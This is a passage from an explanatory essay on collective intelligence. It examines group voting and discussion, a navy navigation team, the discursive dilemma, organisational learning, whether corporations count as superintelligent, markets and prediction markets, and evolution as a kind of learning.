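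Voting works on a similar principle when the answers are not numbers. In a study described in a 2021 review by Rowe and colleagues, Kosinski and colleagues gave people a test of visual puzzles with eight possible answers each, then assembled imaginary groups at random and took each group's most common answer as its own. Individuals averaged an IQ of 122, and groups of twelve averaged 145. The correct answer only needs more votes than any single wrong one, which is likely if people who don't know the answer scatter their guesses.

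The 23-point gain is impressive, but it is measured against the average participant. If scores varied as much as in the general population (a standard deviation of 15), the best of twelve participants would typically score about 146, so the vote would only have matched the best member. Scores in a group averaging 122 probably varied less, in which case the vote did beat the best member. A more practical advantage of voting is that nobody has to know in advance who the best member is.

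*AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) reserves "collective intelligence" for groups that collaborate and distinguishes it from the wisdom of crowds. A vote is therefore a useful baseline for judging a group's discussion. If a vote would have done as well, the discussion did not improve the result.

### When discussion helps

Discussion hinders a group when members wait for their turn, lose their thread, defer to the wrong person or spend time agreeing on what to do. Psychologists call these process losses or coordination losses. In an early experiment with 12 groups of Yale students, which Janssens and colleagues include in their survey, groups that brainstormed together produced significantly fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone, whose ideas the researchers pooled afterwards. Meeting slows brainstorming because only one person can speak at a time, and it helps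 little because nobody needs the others' agreement to have an idea.

Working in pairs does not always improve performance. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020) describes an experiment in which people received either general training or training in one skill, then worked on a set of tasks alone or with a partner. On one task, generalists did better with a specialist than alone or with another generalist. On the other tasks, pairs were not consistently more accurate than individuals.

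The best evidence that conversation can help a group outperform its best member comes from problems whose solutions are easy to check. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues gave such problems to groups of two to five students and to the same number of people working alone. Groups of three or more did better than the best of the individuals, but pairs did not. In a group of three, a member who finds the answer can prove it to the other two, and they can catch that member's mistakes. Silent groups in the T-shaped load puzzle could not explain answers or point out mistakes in this way.

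A group's advantage over individuals also depends on how complex the task is. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) varied how many parts a problem had and how much those parts depended on one another. According to *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform*, a summary from one researcher's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, interacting groups were more efficient than the most efficient individual when the problem was complex, but not when it was simple. A simple problem leaves little work to share, so the effort of coordinating outweighs the help. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* cites this study for the claim that teams almost always beat the best individual on complex tasks. That overstates the result, because the experiment varied the complexity of a single class of problem,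 and its measure of efficiency rewards speed as well as good answers.

Differences between tasks probably explain many of the contradictions in this field. *The Task Space* (Hu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026) begins to map these differences by placing tasks along several dimensions, so that researchers can relate a task's properties to how well teams and individuals perform on it. Experiments so far suggest that a group should talk when members hold different pieces of a complicated problem, or when a right answer is easy to recognise once somebody has found it. For estimates that nobody can check on the spot, such as the number of sweets in a jar, it is usually safer to collect guesses before anyone speaks.

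## Can an organisation know or decide something that none of its members does?

The groups in most of those experiments met for a few hours, did what the researchers asked and broke up. Courts, navies and firms give people different jobs, keep written records and carry on after members leave, so knowledge or decisions that belong to no single member can arise more easily in them.

### A ship's navigation team

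In the 1980s the anthropologist and cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins studied how sailors on a US Navy helicopter carrier, which he calls the *Palau*, worked out where they were. Satellite positioning was not yet in everyday use, so near the shore they relied on landmarks. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, summarise the routine, which a team of up to ten repeated about every three minutes:

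1. On a signal over the intercom, two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks through a telescopic instrument and read off the compass bearing of each.
2. They speak the bearings over the intercom to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. The plotter uses a tool like a protractor to draw a line on the chart for each bearing. The ship is where the lines cross.
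4. Another sailor measures the depth of the water, and the navigator and an assistant supervise and interpret the results.

Two bearing lines would be enough to give a position, but they cross somewhere even if one is wrong. Three lines form a small triangle, and a mistake makes it bigger. A sailor who reads 94 degrees instead of 84 on a landmark 2,000 yards away shifts that line by about 350 yards, which the plotter will notice. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, found that sailors on the ships they observed made errors at a surprisingly high rate, but the teams caught and corrected virtually all of them. One reason is that sailors start with the bearings and move up to the plotting, so whoever spots a bad bearing has usually done the job that produced it.

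Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, concluded that a ship's navigation team and its instruments together do the computing. On his account, computation happens when information passes from one medium to another, in this case from an angle in a sight to a spoken number, a written number and finally a pencil line on a chart. Some steps happen in people's heads and others on paper. The sailor reading the bearing doesn't need to know where the ship is, and the plotter doesn't need to see the landmark. Hutchins argues that because so much depends on how the work is organised, groups must have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from knowledge of their members alone.

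The statistician Cosma Shalizi objects, in his review *Naval Collective Intelligence*, that the chart is a representation for the sailor in charge of it, not for the ship, and that Hutchins describes no representation that one person could not hold. In a brain, by contrast, Shalizi says nobody can assign an idea to a particular neuron. He is right about the result, since the plotter knows the ship's position as soon as the lines are on the chart. The team's contribution is the calculation, which no member carries out in full. Even this division of labour depends on time pressure. Seifert and Hutchins explain that one person does the whole job on the open sea, and that the work may exceed any individual's capacity only in places such as harbours.

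### When the compass failed

A breakdown on the same ship is better evidence for Hutchins. As the *Palau* entered harbour, an engineering fault disabled its gyrocompass, which had let the sailors read bearings relative to true north. Without it, they could only read the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow, and somebody had to add the ship's heading and two corrections for magnetic error to get the true bearing. With a heading of 30 degrees, corrections of 14 and 2, and a landmark 50 degrees off the bow, the true bearing is 96 degrees. The team had to do this for three landmarks every few minutes while the ship kept moving.

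*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes how the team tried out arrangements rather chaotically, then settled into a stable new division of labour that a designer might have been pleased with. Some of the changes were deliberate, but the way the team divided up the thinking was not. Each person adjusted to the work that reached him, and the adjustments fitted together. Hutchins says that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did.

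The goal test requires this kind of obstacle, which the tasks used to measure group intelligence leave out. The team lost its usual method and reached the same result by another. As when rock ants choose a nest, the pattern came from local responses, and no member had to consider the alternatives. However, this is a single incident, and recordings of what people say can miss a plan that somebody thought of but never mentioned. A sceptic could also accurately describe everything that happened as individuals solving the small problems they faced, but that description alone would not explain why the small solutions added up to a good arrangement.

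### Three judges and two questions

An organisation can also reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose that three judges have to decide whether a defendant must pay for an injury. The law makes him liable only if his negligence caused the harm and he had a duty of care towards the victim. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives these votes:

| | Did he cause the harm? | Did he have a duty of care? | Is he liable? |
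|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | no | no |
| Judge B | no | yes | no |
| Judge C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | **no** |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority's are not. If the court votes directly on liability, the defendant wins two to one. If it votes on the two questions and applies the law to the answers, he loses, although two of the three judges think he should win. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this problem in courts, and the philosopher Philip Pettit, who calls it the discursive dilemma, showed that it can arise in any group that gives reasons for its decisions.

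In another of his examples, every member disagrees with the result. Three workers who own their company have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electric shocks. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can afford the loss. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so a chairperson who takes a vote on each one and applies the agreed rule will announce that the group is in favour.

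The same thing can happen over time. A committee may settle one question in March and another in June, with different majorities, and find in September that those decisions commit it to something most members oppose. It can then accept the consequence, reverse an earlier decision or contradict itself.

### From inconsistent votes to group agents

Pettit and the philosopher Christian List proved that no voting rule can always avoid the dilemma if it accepts any consistent set of individual opinions, counts everybody equally and settles each question only by the votes on that question, in the same way for every question. Any such rule will sometimes give incomplete or inconsistent answers.

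A large enough majority requirement does guarantee consistency. If more than two-thirds of a group accept each of three statements, fewer than a third reject each one, so at least one member must accept all three. That member is consistent, so the statements can't contradict each other. But under such a rule, groups often fail to decide anything. With three judges, more than two-thirds means all three, and the court in the table would have no view on any of its questions.

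In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit used this result to argue that some groups are agents with attitudes of their own. An agent needs beliefs and goals consistent enough to act on. To act as one, keep its promises and explain itself, a group must put consistency ahead of its members' opinions on at least some questions. Its attitude on a given question can then differ from theirs, and two groups whose members think exactly alike can hold different views because they use different procedures. List and Pettit conclude that treating such a group as having beliefs and goals is the best way to explain and predict what it does. They don't claim that it is conscious, and Pettit explicitly rejects collective consciousness.

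Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, replies that analysing how a group's members interact undermines this argument, for example when they vote strategically. Judge A thinks that the defendant caused the harm but had no duty of care. If she knows that the court will vote question by question, she can vote "no" on causation as well as on duty. The majority on causation then changes, the defendant wins, and the court's "belief" about who caused the harm is just a product of what A wanted. An observer who took it for the court's sincere opinion would misunderstand the case.

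Judges who must publish their reasons may find this harder than committee members voting in secret, so the objection is stronger for some groups than for others. There is also little evidence about how often real groups face the dilemma. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports what it calls the first empirical test of whether the dilemma supports a belief in group minds. It found no gap between the attitudes of groups and those of their members, and concluded that the theory is about how to design institutions.

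Even where the dilemma occurs, it is weak evidence of intelligence, because a spreadsheet could do the chairperson's job in the workers' meeting. The evidence is stronger when members notice that the group's commitments conflict and have to work out which one to give up, since no formula tells them whether to abandon a premise or accept the conclusion. Whether this thinking belongs to the group or to the people arguing is part of a longer dispute about whether we need to talk about group minds at all.

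### Learning and forgetting

Navigation teams have to keep learning just to stay as good as they are. Seifert and Hutchins point out that experienced members leave and are replaced by beginners, who can learn to work together only on the job.

Economists measure how organisations learn by tracking the labour needed per unit of output. In *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936), the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the average labour per aircraft fell by about 20% each time a factory's total output doubled. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the average is 80,000 hours after two aircraft, 64,000 after four and about 51,000 after eight.

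Organisations also forget. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), they estimated how much of a yard's experience lasted from one month to the next, using a model of this form:

$$K_t = \lambda K_{t-1} + q_t$$

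- $K_t$ is the yard's stock of experience in month $t$, measured in ships.
- $q_t$ is the number of ships it builds that month.
- $\lambda$ (lambda) is the share of last month's experience that survives.

Their estimate of $\lambda$ was about 0.75, which would leave a yard only 3% of its experience after a year without work. It would also limit how much experience a yard could accumulate. A yard that builds ten ships a month would never have more than 40 ships' worth, because by then it would be losing ten ships' worth every month. The economist Peter Thompson later used better records and found much slower forgetting, so the 3% is probably far too low. If $\lambda$ were 0.95, the limit would be 200 ships' worth, and more than half of the experience would remain after a year without work.

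Neither estimate shows where the experience was held, and it may all have been in the workers' heads. Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson came closer to an answer in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (2013), a study of a car factory starting production of new models. Defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks. When a second shift started, its defect rate was about as low as the first shift's almost from the beginning. Workers had found the problems, but the solutions had become part of the equipment and procedures that the next shift used. This satisfies the learning test, and there is a good case that it satisfies the ownership test too, because the improvement outlasted the involvement of the people who made it, although the factory's knowledge still had no effect until people used it.

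### Are corporations and states already superhuman?

Some people argue from achievements like these that corporations and states are already superintelligent, meaning far more intelligent than any human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence, which thinks faster than people, quality superintelligence, which thinks better, and collective superintelligence, which combines many lesser minds. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says corporations come closest to the collective kind, although Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any existing group.

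The case that an organisation can do so rests largely on scale and specialisation. No single engineer could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. Robert Miles makes the same point about SpaceX and rockets in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, a video about artificial general intelligence. One engineer knows engines, another aerodynamics and a third electronics, and no one person could be so good at so many things. Organisations also preserve knowledge for a long time in files, standards and procedures. Shalizi imagines an ordinary American town of 200,000 whose residents complain about its hospital, schools, fire department and banks. He argues that the best Roman governor would have needed all his ability to run any one of these to the same standard. He credits mass literacy and centuries of improvement in forms, files and standard procedures, which let ordinary people do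 collectively what exceptional people once could not.

Critics reply that this works only for problems that people can divide up. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, from an AI safety wiki that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found, considers how a company the size of Microsoft would have played Go in 2010. It could have hired strong players and chosen the best, but it would probably not have played much better than that person, and so would have lost to the world champion. Choosing a move, unlike designing an aircraft, does not split into thousands of smaller jobs.

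A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how quickly indivisible work limits a large organisation:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

- $s$ is the share of the work that people must do in sequence.
- $n$ is the number of people who share the rest.

If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, ten people finish it about 5 times as fast as one person, and a thousand people less than 10 times as fast, even ignoring the time they spend in meetings. Miles adds that a firm can do an enormous amount of work in a year and still respond slowly to any one event, because it can't react faster than the people whose decisions it needs.

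For a problem that can't be divided, everyone can at least suggest a solution and the firm can pick the best. Miles simulated this by scoring ideas on a scale where the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 20. If the ideas are independent and the firm always recognises the best one, statistics gives these averages:

| People suggesting ideas | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
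| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |

Miles quotes lower figures, which fit a standard deviation nearer 10, but they also show that each tenfold increase in people brings a smaller improvement. A thousand people still do much better than one of them alone, who would have an idea scoring at least 165 only about once in 1,700 attempts. However, a single thinker whose average idea scored 150 would match a hundred ordinary ones.

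Both assumptions also overstate what a firm can do. Colleagues tend to have similar ideas, and somebody has to recognise the best one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator thought was a mistake, but it proved decisive. Miles argues that a firm would almost certainly have rejected that move even if an employee had proposed it. A good idea may also never reach the people who decide. The blog post *The UFAI among us* claims that corporations pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly.

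Arbital goes further, claiming that corporations are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. It offers no measurements, and hindsight can easily create that impression. In a firm of 10,000 people, someone will have opposed almost any decision that turns out badly, but that person wouldn't necessarily have made better decisions over ten years. To test the claim, researchers would have to record employees' strategic judgements in advance, then compare the most promising individuals with the firm on later decisions.

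*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg and Hutter, describes artificial superintelligence as a system more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organisations of humans. By that standard, a large corporation is a benchmark for superintelligence rather than an example of it.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game on the internet against the World, a team that anyone could join. The team had a day for each move and played whichever one got the most votes. More than 50,000 people voted. Four young players published recommendations. One of them, the 15-year-old American Irina Krush, became the team's main organiser, and she and other strong players pooled their analysis on a public message board. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put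 so much effort into a game.

Arbital and Miles both cite the result of Kasparov's game against the World as evidence that many minds do not combine into a much better one. The result supports them, since tens of thousands of people, with plenty of time and some good organisation, did not play well enough to overwhelm the best human player. But it was only one game, and Kasparov could read the World's discussions while the World could not read his.

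It also doesn't settle the gain test, because Kasparov was not a member of the World. The test would require Krush, or the strongest grandmaster who helped, to play Kasparov alone at the same pace, and nobody arranged those games. The World probably did play better than any of its members would have alone, since they ranked far below Kasparov and he had to work hard against the World.

Chess was also easier to divide up than the argument assumes, because the message board let different people study different replies to a move at the same time. Choosing moves was harder to share, because voters who pick one move at a time face Pettit's dilemma over several months, and one majority can begin an attack that another abandons. Krush's published analysis helped by giving voters a plan to follow from one move to the next. Near the end of the game, one of her recommendations reached the organisers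 too late to guide the vote, and the World chose a weaker move.

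## Is a market intelligent, or does it only combine what traders know?

The World's chess players could read one another's analysis before they voted. Buyers and sellers in a market rarely explain themselves, and most of them see little more than a price, which the economist Friedrich Hayek thought was often all they needed.

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues against central planning by pointing out that nobody has all the knowledge an economy depends on. A shipper knows which vessels are about to sail half-empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle this week. Such facts go out of date quickly, and statistics cannot convey them to a planner because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality.

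Hayek's example was tin. Suppose a source of supply disappears. The price rises, and manufacturers use less tin or switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive, so their users cut back too. Hardly any of these people know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin, and the cause makes no difference to what they should do. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network. He added that a single mind with all the information might conceivably have reached the same solution.

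### Markets in a classroom

Vernon Smith, an economist then at Purdue University, tested part of this idea on small groups in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962). He gave each buyer a card with the most they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller a card with the least they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. Anyone could call out an offer, and anyone on the other side could accept it. Economists call this a double auction because buyers and sellers both name prices.

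In the first experiment there were 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with cards ranging from $0.75 to $3.25. At $2.00, six buyers and six sellers would be willing to trade, so economic theory predicts that price. The average price was $1.80 in the first round of trading, $2.02 in the third and $2.03 in the fifth. Economists had usually assumed that such a result required an enormous number of traders.

The results depended heavily on how people traded. In an earlier experiment by Edward Chamberlin, buyers and sellers walked around and bargained in pairs. Prices fluctuated, and the traders missed many worthwhile deals. When Smith let only the sellers call out prices, the price settled less reliably and ended below the prediction.

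### Traders who bid at random

In the late 1980s Shyam Sunder taught a course on computerised trading at Carnegie Mellon University, and his students challenged him to enter a program of his own. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that he and Dhananjay Gode wrote one line of code. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer offered a random price between zero and what the good was worth to it. The program had no memory and no objective to maximise.

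In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) compared markets by allocative efficiency, the share of the largest possible gain from trade that traders achieve. If a seller with a cost of $60 sells to a buyer who values the good at $100, they gain $40 between them, whatever the price. A market of twelve copies of a program that made random bids and offers reached about 99% efficiency, the same as a market of students. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency came largely from the structure of the auction, not from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

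A simple case shows how rules can do this. Suppose one person values a painting at $100, a large crowd of others value it at $50, and the owner will sell at any price. Everyone bids a random amount up to their own value, and the highest bid wins. Somebody in the crowd will bid almost $50, so the first person wins about half the time. When she loses, the painting goes to someone who values it at $50 less, so the average waste is $25, a quarter of the possible gain. If the crowd valued the painting at $90, she would lose nine times out of ten, but each time would waste only $10. If they valued it at $10, she would lose only one time in ten, but that would waste $90. The average waste is never more than a quarter of the possible gain, even though no bidder has thought about it. Sunder calculates that letting sellers name prices too raises the guaranteed minimum share of the gain from 75% to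 81%.

He concludes that the rules contain a kind of intelligence. Marginal Revolution's *The Supply and Demand Model Predicts Behavior in Thousands of Experiments* (2020), an economics blog post about a large set of classroom markets, goes further and claims that "the market is intelligent even when the traders are not".

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that prices in the random markets did not really settle. The standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53, compared with 1.70 for people and 1.74 for programs that learned from past offers. They also object to Gode and Sunder's description of the no-loss limit as a budget constraint that the market imposes. An auctioneer can stop a buyer from spending more money than she has, but doesn't know what the good is worth to her. Sensible traders impose the no-loss limit on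 themselves, and when Gode and Sunder removed it, efficiency fell.

This objection seems right, and Sunder now writes that he assumes traders have the judgement to avoid losses. "Zero intelligence" is also a misleading name, because each program had exact information about what the good was worth to it, which is the kind of private knowledge Hayek had in mind. The rules largely combined that knowledge, but the traders had to supply it and learn from one another's offers before prices would settle. Rules can also fail when a few traders are powerful. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports that giving some traders market power consistently pushed prices away from the predicted level.

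### How a betting market learns

Prediction markets make it easier to see what a market adds, because traders bet on events whose outcomes everyone eventually learns. A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens, and a "no" contract pays $1 if it doesn't. If "yes" costs $0.60, "no" costs $0.40, and people usually read the "yes" price as a 60% chance that the event will happen.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, suppose that every trader follows the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over a long run of bets. The share of her wealth that a trader stakes is

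$$\frac{b_i - p}{1 - p} \ \text{on yes, if } b_i > p, \qquad \frac{p - b_i}{p} \ \text{on no, if } b_i < p$$

- $b_i$ is the probability that trader $i$ gives to the event.
- $p$ is the price of a "yes" contract.
- $w_i$, used below, is her wealth.

Dividing each stake by the price of the contract gives the number of contracts she buys. For "yes" this is $w_i(b_i - p)$ divided by $p(1-p)$, and for "no" it is $w_i(p - b_i)$ divided by the same quantity. Every "yes" needs a matching "no", so the two totals must be equal. The common divisor cancels, which leaves

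$$\sum_i w_i (b_i - p) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The price is therefore the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If three traders with $100 each believe that an event has a probability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 respectively, the price is 0.60.

| Belief | Stake | Wealth if the event happens | Wealth if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $75 on yes | $150 | $25 |
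| 0.6 | nothing | $100 | $100 |
| 0.3 | $50 on no | $50 | $175 |

If the event happens, the three then hold 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the money. When they bet on the next event of the same kind, the price is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.70. If the event does not happen, the next price is 0.45.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs based on evidence, gives the same numbers. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely that hypothesis made the evidence, then divides by how likely the evidence was overall. If each trader is a hypothesis and her share of the wealth is its probability, the first trader's share goes from 1/3 to 1/3 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 1/2, the same share she had after her bet. Biologists describe natural selection with an equation of the same form.

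A market can pass the learning test even if none of its traders learns anything. In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, 100 traders had fixed beliefs about the probability of an event, spread evenly between 0 and 1. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 trials, the traders who believed the probability was about two-thirds were the richest, and wealth was distributed almost exactly as Bayes' rule would distribute probability. The price had moved as a rational learner's estimate would. The market matches a rational learner exactly only if all traders follow the Kelly rule and ignore what the price reveals about other people's information, and real traders don't do this.

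### Can the price beat the best trader?

Beygelzimer and colleagues measure errors by log loss, which is $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave an event a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 if it happens and 2.30 if it does not. They prove that the market's total loss can exceed the best trader's by at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is that trader's starting share of the wealth. For three equally rich traders the limit is 1.10, however many events they bet on. So the price soon becomes almost as good a guide as the best trader, and no one has to know in advance who that is.

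The same algebra means that, over the whole run, the price in an ideal Kelly market can match the best trader on the gain test but can't beat her. A Kelly trader gets richer when her forecasts have a lower total loss than the price, and poorer when they have a higher one. Bets only move money between traders, so the traders can't all get poorer, and at least one must have matched or beaten the price.

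Real bettors often stake only a fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends. Wealth then shifts more slowly, and the price stays closer to an average of everyone's beliefs. That average can be more accurate than every individual, as it was with the sweets in the jar, so markets with more cautious traders may pass the gain test. However, their prices take longer to reflect which traders are right.

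### Prediction markets in practice

Actual markets have a good forecasting record. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites a comparison of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, with 964 polls from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004, in which the market was closer to the result 74% of the time. For company earnings, Roberto Gómez-Cram reports in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that prices on the exchange Polymarket one day before an announcement pointed to the right outcome 78% of the time, against 62% for analysts. *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that analysts update their forecasts infrequently, so part of the market's lead may come from fresher information.

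Gomez-Cram also cites the 2024 presidential election, when Polymarket gave Donald Trump about a 55% chance and a New York Times poll showed Kamala Harris narrowly ahead. This is much weaker evidence, because 55% is close to even odds and a single election can't show whether such a forecast was good.

It is less clear why prices are accurate. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) describes the usual explanation, that the price averages many scattered pieces of information. If so, accuracy should improve with the number of traders. But Gomez-Cram and his colleagues found that, of 1.7 million Polymarket accounts, the roughly 3% that made persistent profits did most to move prices towards the right answer. The majority produced most of the trading volume but did not improve accuracy, and their losses paid the informed minority.

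*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) supports this account for the 2024 election. The group of traders who seemed to be expressing a political preference bet mostly on Harris and had the lowest returns, while the group that accounted for most of the money bet mostly on Trump and had the highest. These returns are weak evidence by themselves because Trump won. The better evidence is that casual traders from Democratic and Republican areas differed by about seven percentage points in which way they bet, while traders with more than 100 trades showed no such difference. But Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, who analysed 588 million Polymarket trades, warn that the modest persistence they found in traders' success may reflect how the sample was selected, not skill.

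If a small minority of skilled people do most of the forecasting, it is harder for a market to pass the ownership test. The market still contributes by paying these people to reveal what they know and giving more weight to those who have been right, but this is closer to finding and funding experts than to having a thought none of them had.

The same 2026 paper cites the economist Charles Manski's objection that prices are only a loose guide to what traders believe on average. If traders have equal sums of money, care only about expected profit and stake everything they have, a price of 0.60 means only that 60% of them think the probability is above 0.60 and 40% think it is below. Their average belief could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.84. The average in the Kelly market therefore depends on how people bet as well as on what they believe.

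Some errors in market prices are systematic. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that prices for political events on Polymarket and Kalshi tend to be too close to 50%, so events that the market rates as likely happen more often than the price implies. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports that markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. It also describes an experiment on Manifold, a play-money site, in which random trades shifted prices for weeks, especially in markets with few traders. Correcting a price requires informed people who are willing to bet against the mistake. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) adds that much of the evidence for accuracy comes from exchanges that capped each trader's stake at a few thousand dollars. That evidence is less reassuring about newer markets, where a rich trader with a mistaken view can bet far more.

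### Bubbles

Success was easier in Smith's early markets because nobody could buy a unit in order to resell it. In 1988 he, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams reported experiments in which traders could resell. The traders dealt in an asset that paid a random dividend at the end of each of 15 periods, and everyone knew the odds. The average dividend was 24 cents, so the asset was worth about $3.60 at the start and 24 cents less after each payment. In 14 of 22 experiments the price rose far above this value and then crashed. Experience made bubbles less likely but did not eliminate them.

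Every trader had the information needed to work out the value, so dispersed knowledge was not the problem. But when people can resell, the most they should pay depends on what they expect others to pay later, so a trader who knows the true value may still buy above it. The market price was then a worse estimate of the value than each trader could have made with simple arithmetic, so these markets clearly failed the gain test.

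### Does a market want anything?

Markets arguably pass the goal test. Hayek observed that when one supplier fails, another steps in. Smith also changed the conditions of supply or demand partway through some of his markets. In one, the predicted price rose from about $3.13 to $3.45. The average price overshot to $3.68 in the next round, then fell back to $3.52. Different trades between different people led towards the new balance.

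Smith identified a quantity that such a market minimises. It is the total profit that buyers and sellers would make at a given price if everyone willing to trade could do so, including those who would fail to find a partner. In his first experiment, this total is $8.50 at a price of $2.50 and reaches its minimum of $7.50 at $2.00, the predicted price. He thought this made Adam Smith's "invisible hand" more visible and more purposeful. Paul Samuelson had already called a similar quantity artificial, because no trader would know or care about it.

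Vernon Smith's own comparison with electric circuits supports Samuelson's side. Current divides between wires in the way that produces the least heat, but nobody thinks the circuit is trying to do so. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* likewise groups price discovery in markets with the "selfish herd", in which animals bunch together because each is hiding behind the others. In both, a useful collective result comes from individuals pursuing something else.

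Another difficulty is that a market's total demand can be inconsistent even when each person's demand is consistent. Suppose a fisher owns 20 fish and always eats two fish with one loaf, while a baker owns 20 loaves and always eats two loaves with one fish. A visiting merchant offers to trade with both at fixed prices.

| Prices | Fisher wants | Baker wants | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| fish $1, loaf $2 | 10 fish, 5 loaves | 8 fish, 16 loaves | 18 fish, 21 loaves |
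| fish $2, loaf $1 | 16 fish, 8 loaves | 5 fish, 10 loaves | 21 fish, 18 loaves |

Together the fisher and the baker own 20 of each good, so they sell fish when it is cheap and buy it when it is expensive. A single person who did this would contradict herself. She would choose a $60 basket when she could have had the other for $57, then choose the other basket once it cost $60 and the first cost $57. Neither the fisher nor the baker has done anything odd, but the pair's tastes seem to change with the price because the one who likes fish is richer when fish is expensive.

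In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that such cases are not isolated. If there are at least as many people as goods, total demand can respond to prices in almost any way, subject to a few mild restrictions. For example, only relative prices matter, and the value of what people want to buy must equal the value of what they want to sell. This does not show that real markets behave so strangely, but it does mean that a market of rational traders need not act like a rational agent as a whole.

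The example of the fisher and the baker also casts doubt on the idea that markets always return to balance. With no merchant, the amounts they want to trade match when fish and loaves cost the same. But if fish becomes slightly cheaper, the fisher offers more than the baker wants, and the unsold fish pushes the price down further.

A defender of market intelligence could reply that people contradict themselves too, and that the inconsistency decoys cause in lone ants doesn't show that ants have no goals. But an ant swayed by a decoy ends up with a worse nest than she could have had. The fisher and the baker can't fall short as a pair in this way, because the only preferences involved are their own, and both have what they want at the prices they face. A committee caught in Pettit's dilemma can at least notice that its commitments conflict and decide which to give up, which a price cannot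 do.

Hayek described the economic problem as serving "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". On that description, a market is a good instrument that sometimes learns, but the goals belong to the people who use it. When traders want something different, the price settles somewhere else, and nothing in the market resists the change. A market would show evidence of having its own goal if it kept returning to some outcome after its traders had stopped wanting it, and found a new route there when they tried to prevent it.

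## Can evolution, ecosystems or the whole Earth be intelligent?

When Kelly bettors trade with one another, money moves between them as Bayes' rule moves probability between hypotheses. Natural selection moves shares of a population between types in the same way, which is one reason why some biologists describe evolution as a learner. The basic model of selection is the replicator equation:

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\, w_i}{\bar{w}}$$

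- $x_i$ is the share of the population that belongs to type $i$.
- $w_i$ is the type's fitness, here the average number of descendants that each member leaves in the next generation.
- $\bar{w}$ is the average fitness of the whole population.
- $x_i'$ is the type's share in the next generation.

Suppose that 10% of the bacteria in a flask can digest a new sugar and leave three descendants each, while the rest leave one. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 descendants, so the share of sugar-eaters rises to 0.1 × 3 / 1.2 = 25% after one generation, then to 50% and 75%. Bayes' rule gives the same percentages for a doctor who gives a diagnosis a 10% chance and then sees a test result that is three times as likely if the diagnosis is right as if it is wrong. She should raise her estimate to 25%, and two more such results should take it to 50% and 75%.

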